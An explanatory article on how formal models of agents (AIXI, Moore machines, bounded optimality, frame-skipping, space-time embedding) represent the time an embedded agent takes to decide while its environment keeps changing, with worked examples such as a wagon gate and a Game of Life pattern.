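# Modelling time for embedded agents whose environment runs at a different speed

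## Embedded agents and the assumption that the world waits

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts on. Examples include a factory robot, whose motors and processor obey the same physics as the parts it handles, and a program that edits files on the computer that runs it. The environment therefore keeps changing while the agent works out what to do. Many mathematical models of decision-making assume instead that the environment stands still until the agent has chosen. Researchers study this problem in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they can reason), computer science, and reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a program learns from rewards).

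These fields share a few terms. An agent is anything that takes in information and selects what to do, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. The environment's state at any moment is everything about it that affects what happens next, and a transition is a change from one state to another. The agent receives observations, such as camera images, which usually show only part of the state. It takes actions, such as moving a limb, which can affect the next transition.

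*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses two characters to contrast agents outside and inside their worlds. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen, affects only through the controller, and can hold in his head in full. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an agent like Emmy: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts similar to those around it.

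The last item on that list implies a role for time, although the list does not mention it. If Emmy's thinking is a process in the world like any other, it takes up some of the world's time. Alexei's thinking takes up none, because Demski and Garrabrant treat his game as a function from a sequence of button presses to a sequence of pixels, and its output does not depend on how long he takes to choose the presses. Real video games often keep running while the player hesitates.

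### One round of the turn-based model

The standard formal version of Alexei is AIXI, which Hutter (2012) presents in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight. At each turn it takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, averaged over all the programs that agree with what it has seen so far.

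*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine has a private work tape, and two other tapes connect them. The agent writes on one for the environment to read, and the environment writes on the other for the agent to read. Round *k* goes as follows.

1. The agent's machine computes for as many steps as it needs and writes an action.
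2. The environment's machine reads the action.
3. The environment's machine computes for as many steps as it needs and writes a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward.
4. The agent's machine reads the percept, and round *k* + 1 begins.

Neither machine can read a symbol until the other has written it, so each has to wait for the other. *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, describes the waiting machine as "effectively suspended". Each machine keeps its own time, and the two times are connected only at the points where a percept or an action passes between the machines.

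This is the turn-based model. Its other names are confusing because "synchronous" has two opposite meanings. Zimmermann and colleagues call the turn-based model "locally synchronous" and reserve "synchronous" for the shared-step model, in which both machines move at every step and neither waits. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) uses "synchronous" for an environment that waits until the agent has finished.

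Reinforcement learning usually has the same turns, and there one can point to the exact place where the waiting enters. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of moving from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ as a sum over actions (an integral, if the actions form a continuum):

$$\kappa(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = \sum_a p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\,\pi(a \mid s_t)$$

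Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and $p$ gives the probability of each next state. Both factors use the same $s_t$, so the action takes effect in the same state the agent observed when choosing it.

### What the turns hide

In this model, thinking takes no time. Hutter gives the example of the RSA cipher, which protects a message with the product of two large primes. Anyone who can find the primes can read the message. A program that finds them by brute search is short, so AIXI gives it considerable weight and has little to learn before it can decrypt. The program is hopelessly slow to run, but this makes no difference because the theory measures efficiency in rounds of interaction and ignores computation. Hutter chose this deliberately. He regards separating efficiency in interaction from efficiency in computation as one of the insights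 that made an elegant theory possible, though he adds that computation time matters in the real world.

Turn-taking gives the agent more time than it may appear to. AIXI is only limit-computable, which means a program can produce a sequence of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but in general there is no way to tell when it has settled. Taken literally, the model makes the environment wait forever, because step 1 of the first round never ends.

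Hutter's answer was a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which competes with every program that is at most *l* bits long, takes at most *t* steps per round, and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its expected reward. If a program exceeds *t* steps, AIXI*tl* stops it and substitutes an arbitrary output. AIXI*tl* needs on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps per round. For programs of only 100 bits, allowed a single step each, that is about $10^{30}$ steps, or about 40,000 years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second. The model assumes that the environment waits while the agent completes these steps. The bound limits the agent's work, but the model still cannot represent what the environment does in the meantime.

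The agent cannot see the environment's work either. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that an agent in the turn-based model cannot know whether the environment took a second or a billion years to produce the current percept. The agent reads the same symbol in the same round in both cases.

The turn-based model is accurate when the environment stays still while the agent chooses, as in chess without a clock and most simulated worlds. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) divides a typical simulated experiment into six computational steps that run one after another, and simulated time advances during only one of them. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a walking robot for research, likewise notes that the time from observation to action shrinks to zero in a simulator because the simulation's clock is not running. On a physical robot the clock always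 runs, so the agent always works from information that is already old. Ramstedt and Pal call it a trick to apply the turn-based mathematics to a real-time problem by pausing the simulator or making sure that choosing an action takes negligible time. The second method is a fair approximation when the agent chooses quickly, but it fails when the agent needs time to think.

### Order, count and duration

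A model of time can represent the order of events, the number of steps between them, or durations. For a robot arm picking parts off a moving belt, the model might represent that the camera took its picture before the gripper closed, that the belt moved on four times in between, or that forty milliseconds passed.

None of these can simply replace another. A count determines a duration only if every step takes the same known time, and a duration determines a count of computing steps only if the machine's speed is known. An order determines neither, and it may leave some pairs of events unordered, such as events on distant computers that share no clock. *World model*, a short reference entry on agent foundations, lists several of the representations in use: an ordered set of times along which a state evolves, the number of steps a Turing machine performs, and the passing of values along the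 arrows of a causal diagram. The entry leaves open which is best.

The turn-based model supplies a complete order of events and a count of rounds. Hutter notes that it can even represent simultaneous moves, as in rock-paper-scissors, if the environment does not see the agent's latest action until it has produced its own percept. But the model has no count of steps within a turn that applies to both agent and environment, and it does not represent durations.

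A recent benchmark for AI models lets the experimenter choose among the three. In *Realtime-Bench* (2026) a model receives an observation at environment time $t$, and its action takes effect at

$$t^{\text{act}} = t + \Delta t$$

after the environment has advanced through the interval. Under the "wall clock" setting, $\Delta t$ is the time the model actually took to respond, a duration. Under the "token clock" it depends on how many tokens the model generated first (tokens are the word fragments that a language model outputs one after another), so a count of the agent's steps determines the delay. Under the "paused clock" $\Delta t$ is zero, and what remains is the order of turns.

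### Speed ratio and decision latency

Once the environment no longer waits, two quantities describe the agent's position. The speed ratio is the number of environment steps that take place during one agent step, where an environment step is one transition of the environment's state and an agent step is one basic step of the agent's computation. Decision latency is the time between an observation and the moment the action based on it takes effect, in environment steps or in seconds. If a decision takes $n$ agent steps and the speed ratio is $\rho$, then, leaving aside delays in sensors and motors,

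$$\text{decision latency} = \rho \cdot n \ \text{environment steps.}$$

Suppose the belt runs at half a metre per second and the model updates it every 10 milliseconds, so that a part moves 5 millimetres per environment step. If the robot's processor performs one basic step per microsecond, the speed ratio is 0.0001, which means the robot takes 10,000 steps for each environment step. A simple decision of 40,000 agent steps has a latency of four environment steps, in which the part moves 2 centimetres. A careful plan of two million agent steps has a latency of 200 environment steps, in which the part moves a metre. A speed ratio far below one therefore does not guarantee that the agent can keep up, because the latency is the ratio multiplied by the number of agent steps in the deliberation.

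The speed ratio also depends on how finely the modeller divides the environment's time. With an update every 5 milliseconds, the ratio and the latency in environment steps both double, while the latency in seconds and the 2 centimetres stay the same. Speed ratios are comparable only if they use the same kind of step. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, the interval between updates is a parameter of the environment, and a shorter interval puts the agent under more time pressure. This holds when each update brings as much change as before, because the environment then runs faster, but dividing the same motion into smaller steps adds no pressure.

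An environment that does not wait also needs a default action, often "do nothing", for when the agent has not yet decided. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) concludes that this changes what an agent is. In the turn-based model, an agent is a function from what it has seen to an action, so two agents with the same function are the same agent, however long each takes. In an environment that advances at fixed intervals, an agent is a procedure that takes time to run, and a slower procedure for the same function is a worse agent.

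### Two senses of "faster"

Calling an environment faster than an agent can mean that it changes more often per agent step or that it performs more computation per agent step. One of these can be true without the other.

A light that switches on or off at every environment step, a thousand times during each agent step, is far faster than the agent in the first sense. Yet it does almost no computation, and an agent that has seen it at one step can predict its state at any later step from whether the number of steps between is even or odd. Acting on the prediction is harder. An agent that has to press a button while the light is on must know its own decision latency exactly, because an error of one environment step, a thousandth of an agent step, means it presses while the light is off.

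Suppose a machine works for years to find the prime factors of a very large number, prints them, and starts on the next number. If each new printout counts as an environment step, the speed ratio is tiny and the agent has ample time to respond. But unless it knows a shortcut, the agent cannot predict the next printout without doing a comparable amount of work. (Counting every internal transition of the machine as an environment step would make the ratio large, but for an agent that sees and cares about only the printouts, that ratio would not measure how quickly it must act.) Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, study a learner in this position, which sees a stream of bits and does not know how much time the source has "invested" in the next one.

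A quicker or more regular decision helps the agent with the light. Responding a second sooner is worthless with the factoring machine, where the agent needs more computing power or a better method.

The two senses also differ in how far an embedded agent can escape them. Whether the environment changes too often depends on circumstances, since a robot can be given a faster processor or a slower belt. But the agent's computation is part of the environment's, so over any period the environment as a whole performs at least as much computation as the agent. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* lists what an agent larger than its environment can do, such as holding an exact model of it and thinking through every possible course of action, and says that an embedded agent can't do these things in any straightforward way.

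Unlike an embedded agent, AIXI is larger than the environments it considers. Those environments are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate their probabilities ever more closely from below, but AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment falls outside the class that the first one considers.

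That mismatch has a known repair, but it does little to help model time. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) favour a version of AIXI with access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that may themselves consult the oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to contradiction. This puts agent and environment on the same level of computability and yields an algorithm that can be interrupted at any moment for its current best answer. But Wyeth and Hutter say its main limitation is that it still models intelligence with unbounded computation. The algorithm is right only in the limit, so there is no guarantee of how good its answer will be when the part reaches the gripper.

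## Shared steps for agent and environment

The simplest way to remove the waiting is to have agent and environment share a clock and both make a transition at every tick. Zimmermann and colleagues do this with Moore machines, which E. F. Moore introduced in 1956. A Moore machine is a finite-state machine that never halts and emits a symbol at every step. It has a finite set of states $S$, one of which is the start state, an alphabet of input symbols $\Sigma$ and an alphabet of output symbols $\Lambda$. A transition function $T: S \times \Sigma \to S$ gives the next state, and an output function $G: S \to \Lambda$ gives the symbol emitted in each state.

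To couple an agent $A$ to an environment $E$, each machine takes the other's last output as its input:

$$s^A_{i+1} = T_A\big(s^A_i,\, G_E(s^E_i)\big), \qquad s^E_{i+1} = T_E\big(s^E_i,\, G_A(s^A_i)\big)$$

A Moore machine's output depends only on its current state, so the definition is not circular. Both outputs at step $i$ are fixed before either machine reads the other's, and neither machine can react to what it reads before step $i+1$.

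Unlike the Turing machines of the turn-based model, a Moore agent gets only one table lookup per step, so it has to spread a long calculation over several steps and keep the intermediate results in its state. But $G$ assigns an output to every state, including those in the middle of a calculation, so the agent acts on the environment while it is still working out what to do. The output in these states may repeat the agent's last action or give a provisional answer, and the environment receives it like any other output.

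### A gate and a three-step decision

Suppose wagons roll along a track towards a gate, one cell per step. The agent should stop forbidden wagons and let the rest through, and it needs three steps to tell from a wagon's label which kind it is. The agent's output at step $i$ sets the gate's position at step $i+1$. A wagon that reaches the gate, at distance 0, goes through if the gate is open and otherwise stays there until it opens. The agent outputs "open" until it has decided. Here is what happens to a forbidden wagon that the agent first sees at distance 4.

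| Step | Wagon's distance | Gate | Agent's output | Agent's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | open | open | not started |
| 1 | 3 | open | open | one step done |
| 2 | 2 | open | open | two steps done |
| 3 | 1 | open | close | finished |
| 4 | 0 | closed | close | finished |

The decision latency is three environment steps, because the agent uses an observation from step 0 and its answer first affects the transition out of step 3. The gate closes just in time. A forbidden wagon that first appears at distance 3 reaches the gate at step 3, while the gate is still open, and goes through. The agent's reasoning is equally correct in both cases, and in the turn-based model the agent would stop both wagons.

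### A better action or a quicker one

Zimmermann and colleagues use the shared clock to separate two kinds of improvement. Adaptation is finding a better action for the same situation from past observations. Self-improvement is finding the same action sooner, through changes inside the agent. If the gate agent learns that wagons with a certain label derail further down the line and starts stopping them, it has adapted. If it learns to recognise the label in two steps instead of three, it has improved itself, and it can now stop a wagon that first appears at distance 3. Recognising the label faster would make no difference in the turn-based model.

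A Moore machine's transition table never changes, so an agent can modify itself only by moving to a part of its state set from which the same input leads to the same output by a shorter path. Learning a better action also works by moving to a different part of the state set, though the effect is different. The definitions leave a gap, since an action that comes sooner but is slightly worse is neither adaptation nor self-improvement. Zimmermann and colleagues expect their framework to handle such cases as a trade-off between an action's quality and its time, which a score can measure.

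Their measure starts from a family of agents, a family of environments and a score for each pairing. An agent's loss in an environment is the gap between its score and the best score that any agent in the family achieves there. A Gödel agent is one whose largest loss across the environments is as small as possible, a criterion decision theorists call minimax regret. Suppose agent X scores 10 and 5 in two environments, agent Y scores 7 and 7, and agent Z scores 1 and 9. The best scores are 10 and 9, so the largest losses are 4 for X, 3 for Y and 9 for Z, which makes Y the Gödel agent. Slowness lowers an agent's score and so increases its loss.

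The name alludes to Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, self-improving programs that also run while their environment changes. Schmidhuber describes how such a machine works internally, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues define a Gödel agent purely by its results. The self-modifying language-model system in *Gödel Agent* (2024) is different from both. At least one Gödel agent exists whenever the family of agents is finite and the scores are bounded. An infinite family may have none, but for any margin, however small, it contains an agent whose largest loss is within that margin of the lowest possible value. The proofs give no method for finding these agents.

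Scores also depend on how many steps one counts. To avoid an arbitrary cut-off, Zimmermann and colleagues suggest scoring an agent by the probability that it never enters some bad state. Their example is an insurer that receives premiums steadily and pays claims at random times. With their figures, the insurer has a 96 percent chance of never going bankrupt, even with no time limit. For the gate, the score could be the probability that no forbidden wagon ever gets through.

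A small simulation of the framework used 500 random environments, each with five states, four input symbols and six output symbols. Each environment state had a random score between 0 and 10. For each number of agent states from two to eight, 100,000 random agents ran in every environment for 100 steps, and each agent's score was averaged per step. The best agent's estimated loss fell as the number of agent states rose, within a range of about 5.4 to 6 points, and each extra state helped less than the one before.

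Zimmermann and colleagues call this result preliminary, and there is reason to doubt the flattening. An agent with two states, six inputs and four outputs has only 65,536 possible tables, so 100,000 draws cover much of the range. With eight states there are about $10^{48}$ tables, so the best of 100,000 random draws is probably much further from the best possible agent. This would make the larger machines look less useful than they are.

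The simulation also varied the agents' size but not their speed. Every agent made exactly one transition for each transition of the environment, so the simulation provides no evidence about self-improvement that lets an agent act sooner, which was the framework's main selling point.

### Bounded optimality and default actions

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had already put a slow program into step with its environment. They split the agent into a program $l$ and an architecture $M$, the machine that runs it. At each time step $t$, the architecture takes the program, its internal state $I(t)$ and the current percept $O(t)$, and produces a new internal state and an action:

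$$\langle I(t+1),\, A(t) \rangle = M\big(l,\, I(t),\, O(t)\big)$$

The machine can execute only finitely many instructions in one step, so the program often has not reached a decision when the step ends. In that case the action is either null or the same as the previous one, depending on how the designer wrote the program. So an action that follows one percept may be a response to a much earlier one.

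Running the same program on a faster machine changes which actions it produces and when, so Russell and Subramanian treat the result as a different agent function. They call a function computable if some program eventually gives the right output, and feasible on $M$ if some program running on $M$ gives it at the right time. Stopping every forbidden wagon that appears at distance 3 or more is computable, but it may not be feasible on the gate agent's machine.

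A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine does better in the given environments:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected utility of the resulting history of environment states, averaged over the set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. A right answer adds nothing to $V$ if it comes too late to be useful. In tournament chess, a program that searches every line to the end would lose on time before it found the best move. Russell and Subramanian call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began. They note that in chess this could take $10^{50}$ times too long.

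Some program always meets the definition on a machine with finite memory, because there are only finitely many programs to compare. Finding the best one is harder, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know it for chess. Unlike the Gödel agent, bounded optimality also requires a probability for each environment. If the two environments in the earlier example are equally likely, agent X has the highest average score, 7.5 against 7 for Y, so X is optimal by expected score even though Y is the Gödel agent.

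The default action matters as much as any other part of the design, because utility depends on what happens while the program is still running. If the gate agent first sees wagons at distance 2, a default of "open" lets every forbidden one through. With a default of "closed", a permitted wagon arrives at step 2 and waits until the gate opens at step 4. Suppose letting a forbidden wagon through lowers utility by 100 and each step of waiting lowers it by 1. If one wagon in 20 is forbidden, "open" loses an average of 5 per wagon and "closed" loses 1.9. If only one in 100 is forbidden, "open" loses 1 and "closed" loses 1.98, so "open" becomes the better default. For wagons that first appear at distance 4 or more, neither default lowers utility, because the agent always decides in time.

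A default can also improve as the calculation proceeds. Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and must dispatch each letter before the next one arrives. Its first rule takes no time and sends the letter to a reject bin. It then runs a sequence of neural networks, each slower and more accurate than the last, and when the next letter arrives it uses the answer of the best network that has finished. In simulation, at about six letters per minute, the best sequence scored about 7 percent higher than the best single network on the same hardware. This design relies on a signal that the next letter has arrived. Russell and Subramanian do not treat deadlines that come without warning, where the agent would have to commit to an answer before knowing that time was up.

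Models differ in where the default action comes from. In Russell and Subramanian's model, the default is part of the program, so finding the best program includes choosing the default. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, restate the definition with a default action that applies whenever the agent has not finished in its time step. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, the environment waits a fixed interval, checks whether an action is ready, and applies a null action if it is not. An agent in that environment can hold the gate shut while it thinks only if the null action does so. If the interval is long enough for the agent always to finish, the null action never occurs and the model becomes turn-based again.

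### When one side is faster by a fixed amount

So far each agent step has coincided with one environment step. If the environment makes $d$ steps for every agent step, where $d$ is a whole number, the modeller can hold the agent's output $a$ fixed and apply the environment's transition function $d$ times:

$$T_E^{(d)}(s, a) = \underbrace{T_E(\cdots T_E(T_E(s,a),a)\cdots,a)}_{d \text{ times}}$$

This defines a new environment that makes one transition per agent step, and the shared-step model applies to it unchanged. The gate agent's three steps now take $3d$ environment steps, and the gate needs one more to close. The agent can therefore stop a forbidden wagon only if it first sees the wagon at least $3d + 1$ cells away, which is 4 cells when $d = 1$ and 7 when $d = 2$.

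Reinforcement learning uses the same construction, called frame-skipping. The agent looks at a game once every $d$ frames and repeats its action in between. In *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) write the transition probabilities under action $a$ as a matrix $T^a$. Repeating the action $d$ times is equivalent to a single step in an environment with the matrix $(T^a)^d$. The reward for that step is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way, and the discount factor $\gamma$ becomes $\gamma^d$.

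Their agent still chooses instantly when it looks, and then holds its choice. A slow agent's new action starts only after the interval in which it was thinking, so the model has to keep the older action in force until then. Ramstedt and Pal do this by making the state a pair, the environment's state $s_t$ together with the action $a_t$ already on its way:

$$\kappa(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

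The action $a_{t+1}$ depends on $s_t$ but takes effect only in $s_{t+1}$, so the agent has exactly one step to choose it. An agent that needs longer has to be split into stages that each fit into one step, like the three stages of the gate decision.

Composition preserves everything the environment does, but the agent no longer sees what happens between its steps. In the earlier example of a light that switches on or off at every environment step, an agent that looks once every $d$ steps always finds the light in the same state if $d$ is even, so it has no evidence that the light ever changes. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues exclude such cases in their analysis of prediction by assuming that the environment is aperiodic, meaning that it does not cycle with a fixed period. Under this and a few other standard conditions, an agent that skips frames can still learn the correct long-run value of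 following a fixed policy.

For an agent that chooses its own actions, skipping can cost more. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues define the price of inertia as the most an agent can lose, in any state and with any action, by repeating the action once before it acts optimally again:

$$\Delta_M = \max_{s,a}\big(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a^2)\big)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $Q^*(s,a^2)$ is the same with $a$ taken twice. Repeating an action loses little reward for a car on an ordinary road, because the car's state changes little in a few milliseconds. The loss is large at the gate, where one extra step of "open" can let a forbidden wagon through. But repeating actions also makes learning easier, because a game then has fewer steps. On some Atari games, agents that repeated actions for up to 180 frames learned better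 policies than agents that chose more often.

If the agent is the faster side, the modeller composes the agent's transitions instead. Russell and Subramanian write $kM$ for the machine $M$ sped up by a factor of $k$, which divides the speed ratio by $k$. They use it to define a looser standard for programs. A program meets this standard if some constant speed-up would make its worst-case performance at least match that of any other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. They regard slowing the whole environment down by $k$ as a less realistic version of the same idea. Giving the program $k$ times longer to run would not be equivalent, because these programs control when they stop.

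If the ratio is constant but not a whole number, the state must also record the position in a repeating cycle. With three environment steps for every two agent steps, the environment could alternate between one and two steps per agent step, and an extra bit in the state would record which comes next. Ramstedt and Pal similarly use a bit to represent chess in a shared-step model. The bit flips at every step to show whose turn it is, and the board changes only every second step.

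Ramstedt and Pal also prove the converse, that any one-step real-time problem becomes an ordinary turn-based one if the pending action is part of the environment's state. The two models can therefore represent the same interactions. But a turn-based model represents a slow agent correctly only if the modeller has already worked out the delay and built it into the environment, whereas in a shared-step model the delay follows from the number of steps the agent takes. In their experiments, Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, did worse in these augmented environments than in the turn-based originals. They attribute this to its having to learn from data that its actions arrive a step late.

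### When the ratio varies

Suppose the gate agent shares its processor with other programs. The environment makes one step per agent step when the processor is free and three when it is busy, and the processor stays free or busy for the whole decision. The agent has finished the first of its three steps, and a forbidden wagon is at distance 4. If the processor is free, the agent needs two more environment steps to decide and one to close the gate, so it stops the wagon. If the processor is busy, it needs six to decide and one to close the gate, which is too late. The wagon's distance, the gate's position and the stage of the calculation are the same in both cases, so the current state must also include whether the processor is busy in order to determine what can happen next.

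The modeller can, however, leave the ratio out of the state if it is one or three with equal probability at each agent step, independently of everything before. Past ratios then carry no information about future ones, so the modeller can average the two composed transitions. In the situation above, the agent then stops the wagon only if both remaining steps are fast, which has probability one quarter. Real delays are often not independent, since a busy processor or a congested network tends to stay that way for a while.

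Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, study agents whose observations and actions travel over an unreliable link, such as the WiFi connection between a computer and a flying robot. The agent's state contains the latest observation to arrive, the last $K$ actions sent, and two whole numbers, the age of the observation and the delay of the last action to influence it. $K$ is the longest possible total delay, so the list includes every action that may still be on its way. If the delays are constant, the two numbers add no information and can be dropped, but the list of actions is still needed. An agent that received only the delayed observations performed almost at random.

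Varying delays can also change the order in which observations arrive. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) gives an example in which the state from time 3 reaches the agent at time 4, before the state from time 2. The agent uses states strictly in order, so at time 4 it still acts on the state from time 1, although it has already received the one from time 3.

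The agent may also set the interval itself. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) tests this in a fighting game where the agent decides every eight frames by default. One version fixes the interval at other values from 4 to 60 frames, and another draws it at random for each decision. In a third, the agent chooses the interval along with each movement or attack, as part of the same action, so it can commit to a long movement or keep the option of reacting soon.

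With a shared processor, the agent has less direct control over its speed. If the programs that slow it down belong to the environment, the environment's state determines how fast the agent computes, and the agent can change its speed ratio by shutting one of them down.

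## Agents computed by their environment

Orseau and Ring consider the extreme case of the environment's influence on an agent's speed, in which the environment performs every step of the agent's computation. They start with a more familiar agent and move its parts into the environment one at a time.

The familiar agent has a budget of $\tilde t$ computation steps per interaction and $\tilde l$ bits of memory, which hold both its program and its data. The program reads only the latest observation. Within the budget, it must output an action and the program that will run next. The agent can remember an observation only by writing it into the next program, which may otherwise be a copy of the current one. If the budget runs out first, default values replace both outputs, as in bounded optimality. The agent can rewrite itself to be more efficient, but nothing that happens in the environment can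 change $\tilde t$.

Orseau and Ring then put the program and its memory inside the environment, and call the result a space-embedded agent. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program runs. For example, engineers in the environment may install better code, and the agent can try to predict that they will. Actions and observations no longer need separate channels, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. But a separate device still runs the program and returns the result immediately, however long the calculation, so the environment cannot interrupt a calculation unless the modeller restores the budget.

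The last change removes the device, so the environment's own transitions carry out the agent's program. Orseau and Ring call this space-time embedding. They add that running the agent and the environment on the same computer would not be enough, since the environment itself has to compute the agent.

If an agent takes its steps one after another and each consists of at least one environment step, the speed ratio cannot be less than one. The factory robot's ratio was far below one only because the modeller left out the fast transitions inside its processor.

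### The value formula

Orseau and Ring define the best space-time-embedded agent with two lines:

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's memory at step $t$, program and data together. $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of contents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including it. $\Pi$ is the set of all possible contents.
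- $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment produces the content $\pi_t$ next. The turn-based model needed two factors here, one for the agent's choice of action and one for the environment's response.
- $u(\pi_{1:t})$ is the utility of the history so far, a number between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The weights of all steps add up to 1, so the value of an agent is never more than 1.
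- $V(\pi_{1:t})$ on the right is the value of everything that comes after step $t$. It is calculated with the same formula, and this is how the utilities of all later steps enter the total.
- $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of initial programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. The argmax picks the one with the highest value.

The length limit applies only at the start, and afterwards the agent can grow as far as the environment allows. Orseau and Ring include the limit because the best program for a completely unknown environment might be infinitely long. The limit leaves only finitely many programs to compare, so a best one exists.

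The new formula has no budget $\tilde t$ for how much calculation fits between two interactions, because $\rho$ now accounts for this. The variable $t$ counts steps of the environment, and $\rho$ covers the agent's processor along with everything else. If a decision takes 300 steps, the sum includes the memory contents at each of those steps and adds a utility for each. If another program slows the processor down, $\rho$ gives a low probability to contents in which the calculation has advanced. The formula has no default action either, because whatever a half-finished calculation causes in the environment is what the agent does at that moment.

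An agent can also raise its value by getting better hardware, since this changes which contents $\rho$ makes likely. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI*tl* can neither predict nor control such effects. The number of steps it is allowed is a constant in its definition.

Nothing in the formula's sequence of memory contents marks where an observation arrives or an action leaves, so the modeller has to find both before measuring a decision latency. Orseau and Ring accept that this makes it harder to reason about an agent's actions, and that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backward from bounded optimality.

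### An agent that protects a pattern

Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by the same rule, based on their own states and those of nearby cells. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, every cell is either live or dead. The agent starts as a square block of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can come from outside and destroy the heart.

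The best initial block keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time, with each step weighted by $\gamma_t$. The block may need sophisticated ways of detecting and avoiding gliders, but no cell in it has to represent the goal of protecting the heart. The agent may drift away from its original cells, or mix with its surroundings until no clear boundary remains.

How much time does such an agent have? Take an automaton in which each cell reads only its immediate neighbours, so that no influence travels faster than one cell per step. A threat moves along a row towards the heart at a quarter of a cell per step. A sensor stands in the same row, $D$ cells from the heart, and sends a warning at one cell per step to a decision circuit beside the heart. The circuit needs 300 steps to select a defence, which then works instantly. The threat takes $4D$ steps to arrive after passing the sensor,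 and the agent takes $D + 300$ steps to respond. It survives if

$$4D \geq D + 300, \quad\text{that is,}\quad D \geq 100.$$

With the sensor at exactly 100 cells, the warning arrives at step 100, when the threat is still 75 cells away. The decision is ready at step 400, just as the threat reaches the heart. With the sensor at 99 cells, the threat arrives at step 396 and the decision at step 399. The required distance depends on all three quantities:

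| Case | Condition | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $4D \geq D + 300$ | 100 cells |
| Deciding takes 600 steps | $4D \geq D + 600$ | 200 cells |
| Warning moves 1/2 cell per step | $4D \geq 2D + 300$ | 150 cells |
| Threat moves 1/2 cell per step | $2D \geq D + 300$ | 300 cells |
| Threat moves 1 cell per step | $D \geq D + 300$ | none |

Placing the decision circuit next to the sensor would not help, because its output would have to cross the same 100 cells that the warning would otherwise cross. If a threat travels as fast as the warning, the warning comes too late however far out the sensor is, so only a defence that is always in place can protect the heart.

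An agent that takes longer to think also has to be larger. A square block with the heart at its centre and sensors 100 cells out on every side measures 201 by 201 cells, or 40,401 cells. If deciding takes twice as long, the sensors must be 200 cells out and the block needs 160,801 cells, about four times as many. An agent with a smaller limit $\tilde l$ would have to build its outer sensors after the start, and would be vulnerable to any threat that arrived before they were ready.

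### The agent's steps among the world's steps

In a cellular automaton, the rest of the grid changes while the agent computes. But an environment that computes an agent need not change elsewhere in the meantime. One can show this by treating the agent and the model of the world as Turing machines and asking when the first is embedded in the second.

A diagram can represent a Turing machine's program. Each point is a state of the machine's control unit, and each arrow is a transition, labelled with the symbol the machine reads, the symbol it writes and the movement of its head. Let $A$ be the agent's machine and $M$ the world's. A simulation embedding is a relation between states of $A$ and states of $M$ that meets two conditions. First, every initial state of $A$ is paired with at least one state of $M$. Second, whenever $p$ is paired with $q$ and an arrow leads from $p$ to $p'$, an arrow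 with the same label leads from $q$ to some state $q'$ that is paired with $p'$.

Following the arrows from an initial state produces a replica of the agent inside the world. The world may run this replica once, many times or never again, so the relation can represent an agent that destroys itself. But once the replica starts, it runs without interruption until it halts, and nothing else in the world changes in the meantime. A simulation embedding therefore reproduces the turn-based model inside a single machine.

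A weak simulation embedding loosens the second condition. After $M$ makes the transition that matches the agent's, it may follow any path of further arrows before it reaches the state paired with $p'$. Other events in the world can happen along that path. The path only has to exist, and the world may leave it and never return, for example if an anvil falls on the agent during a calculation.
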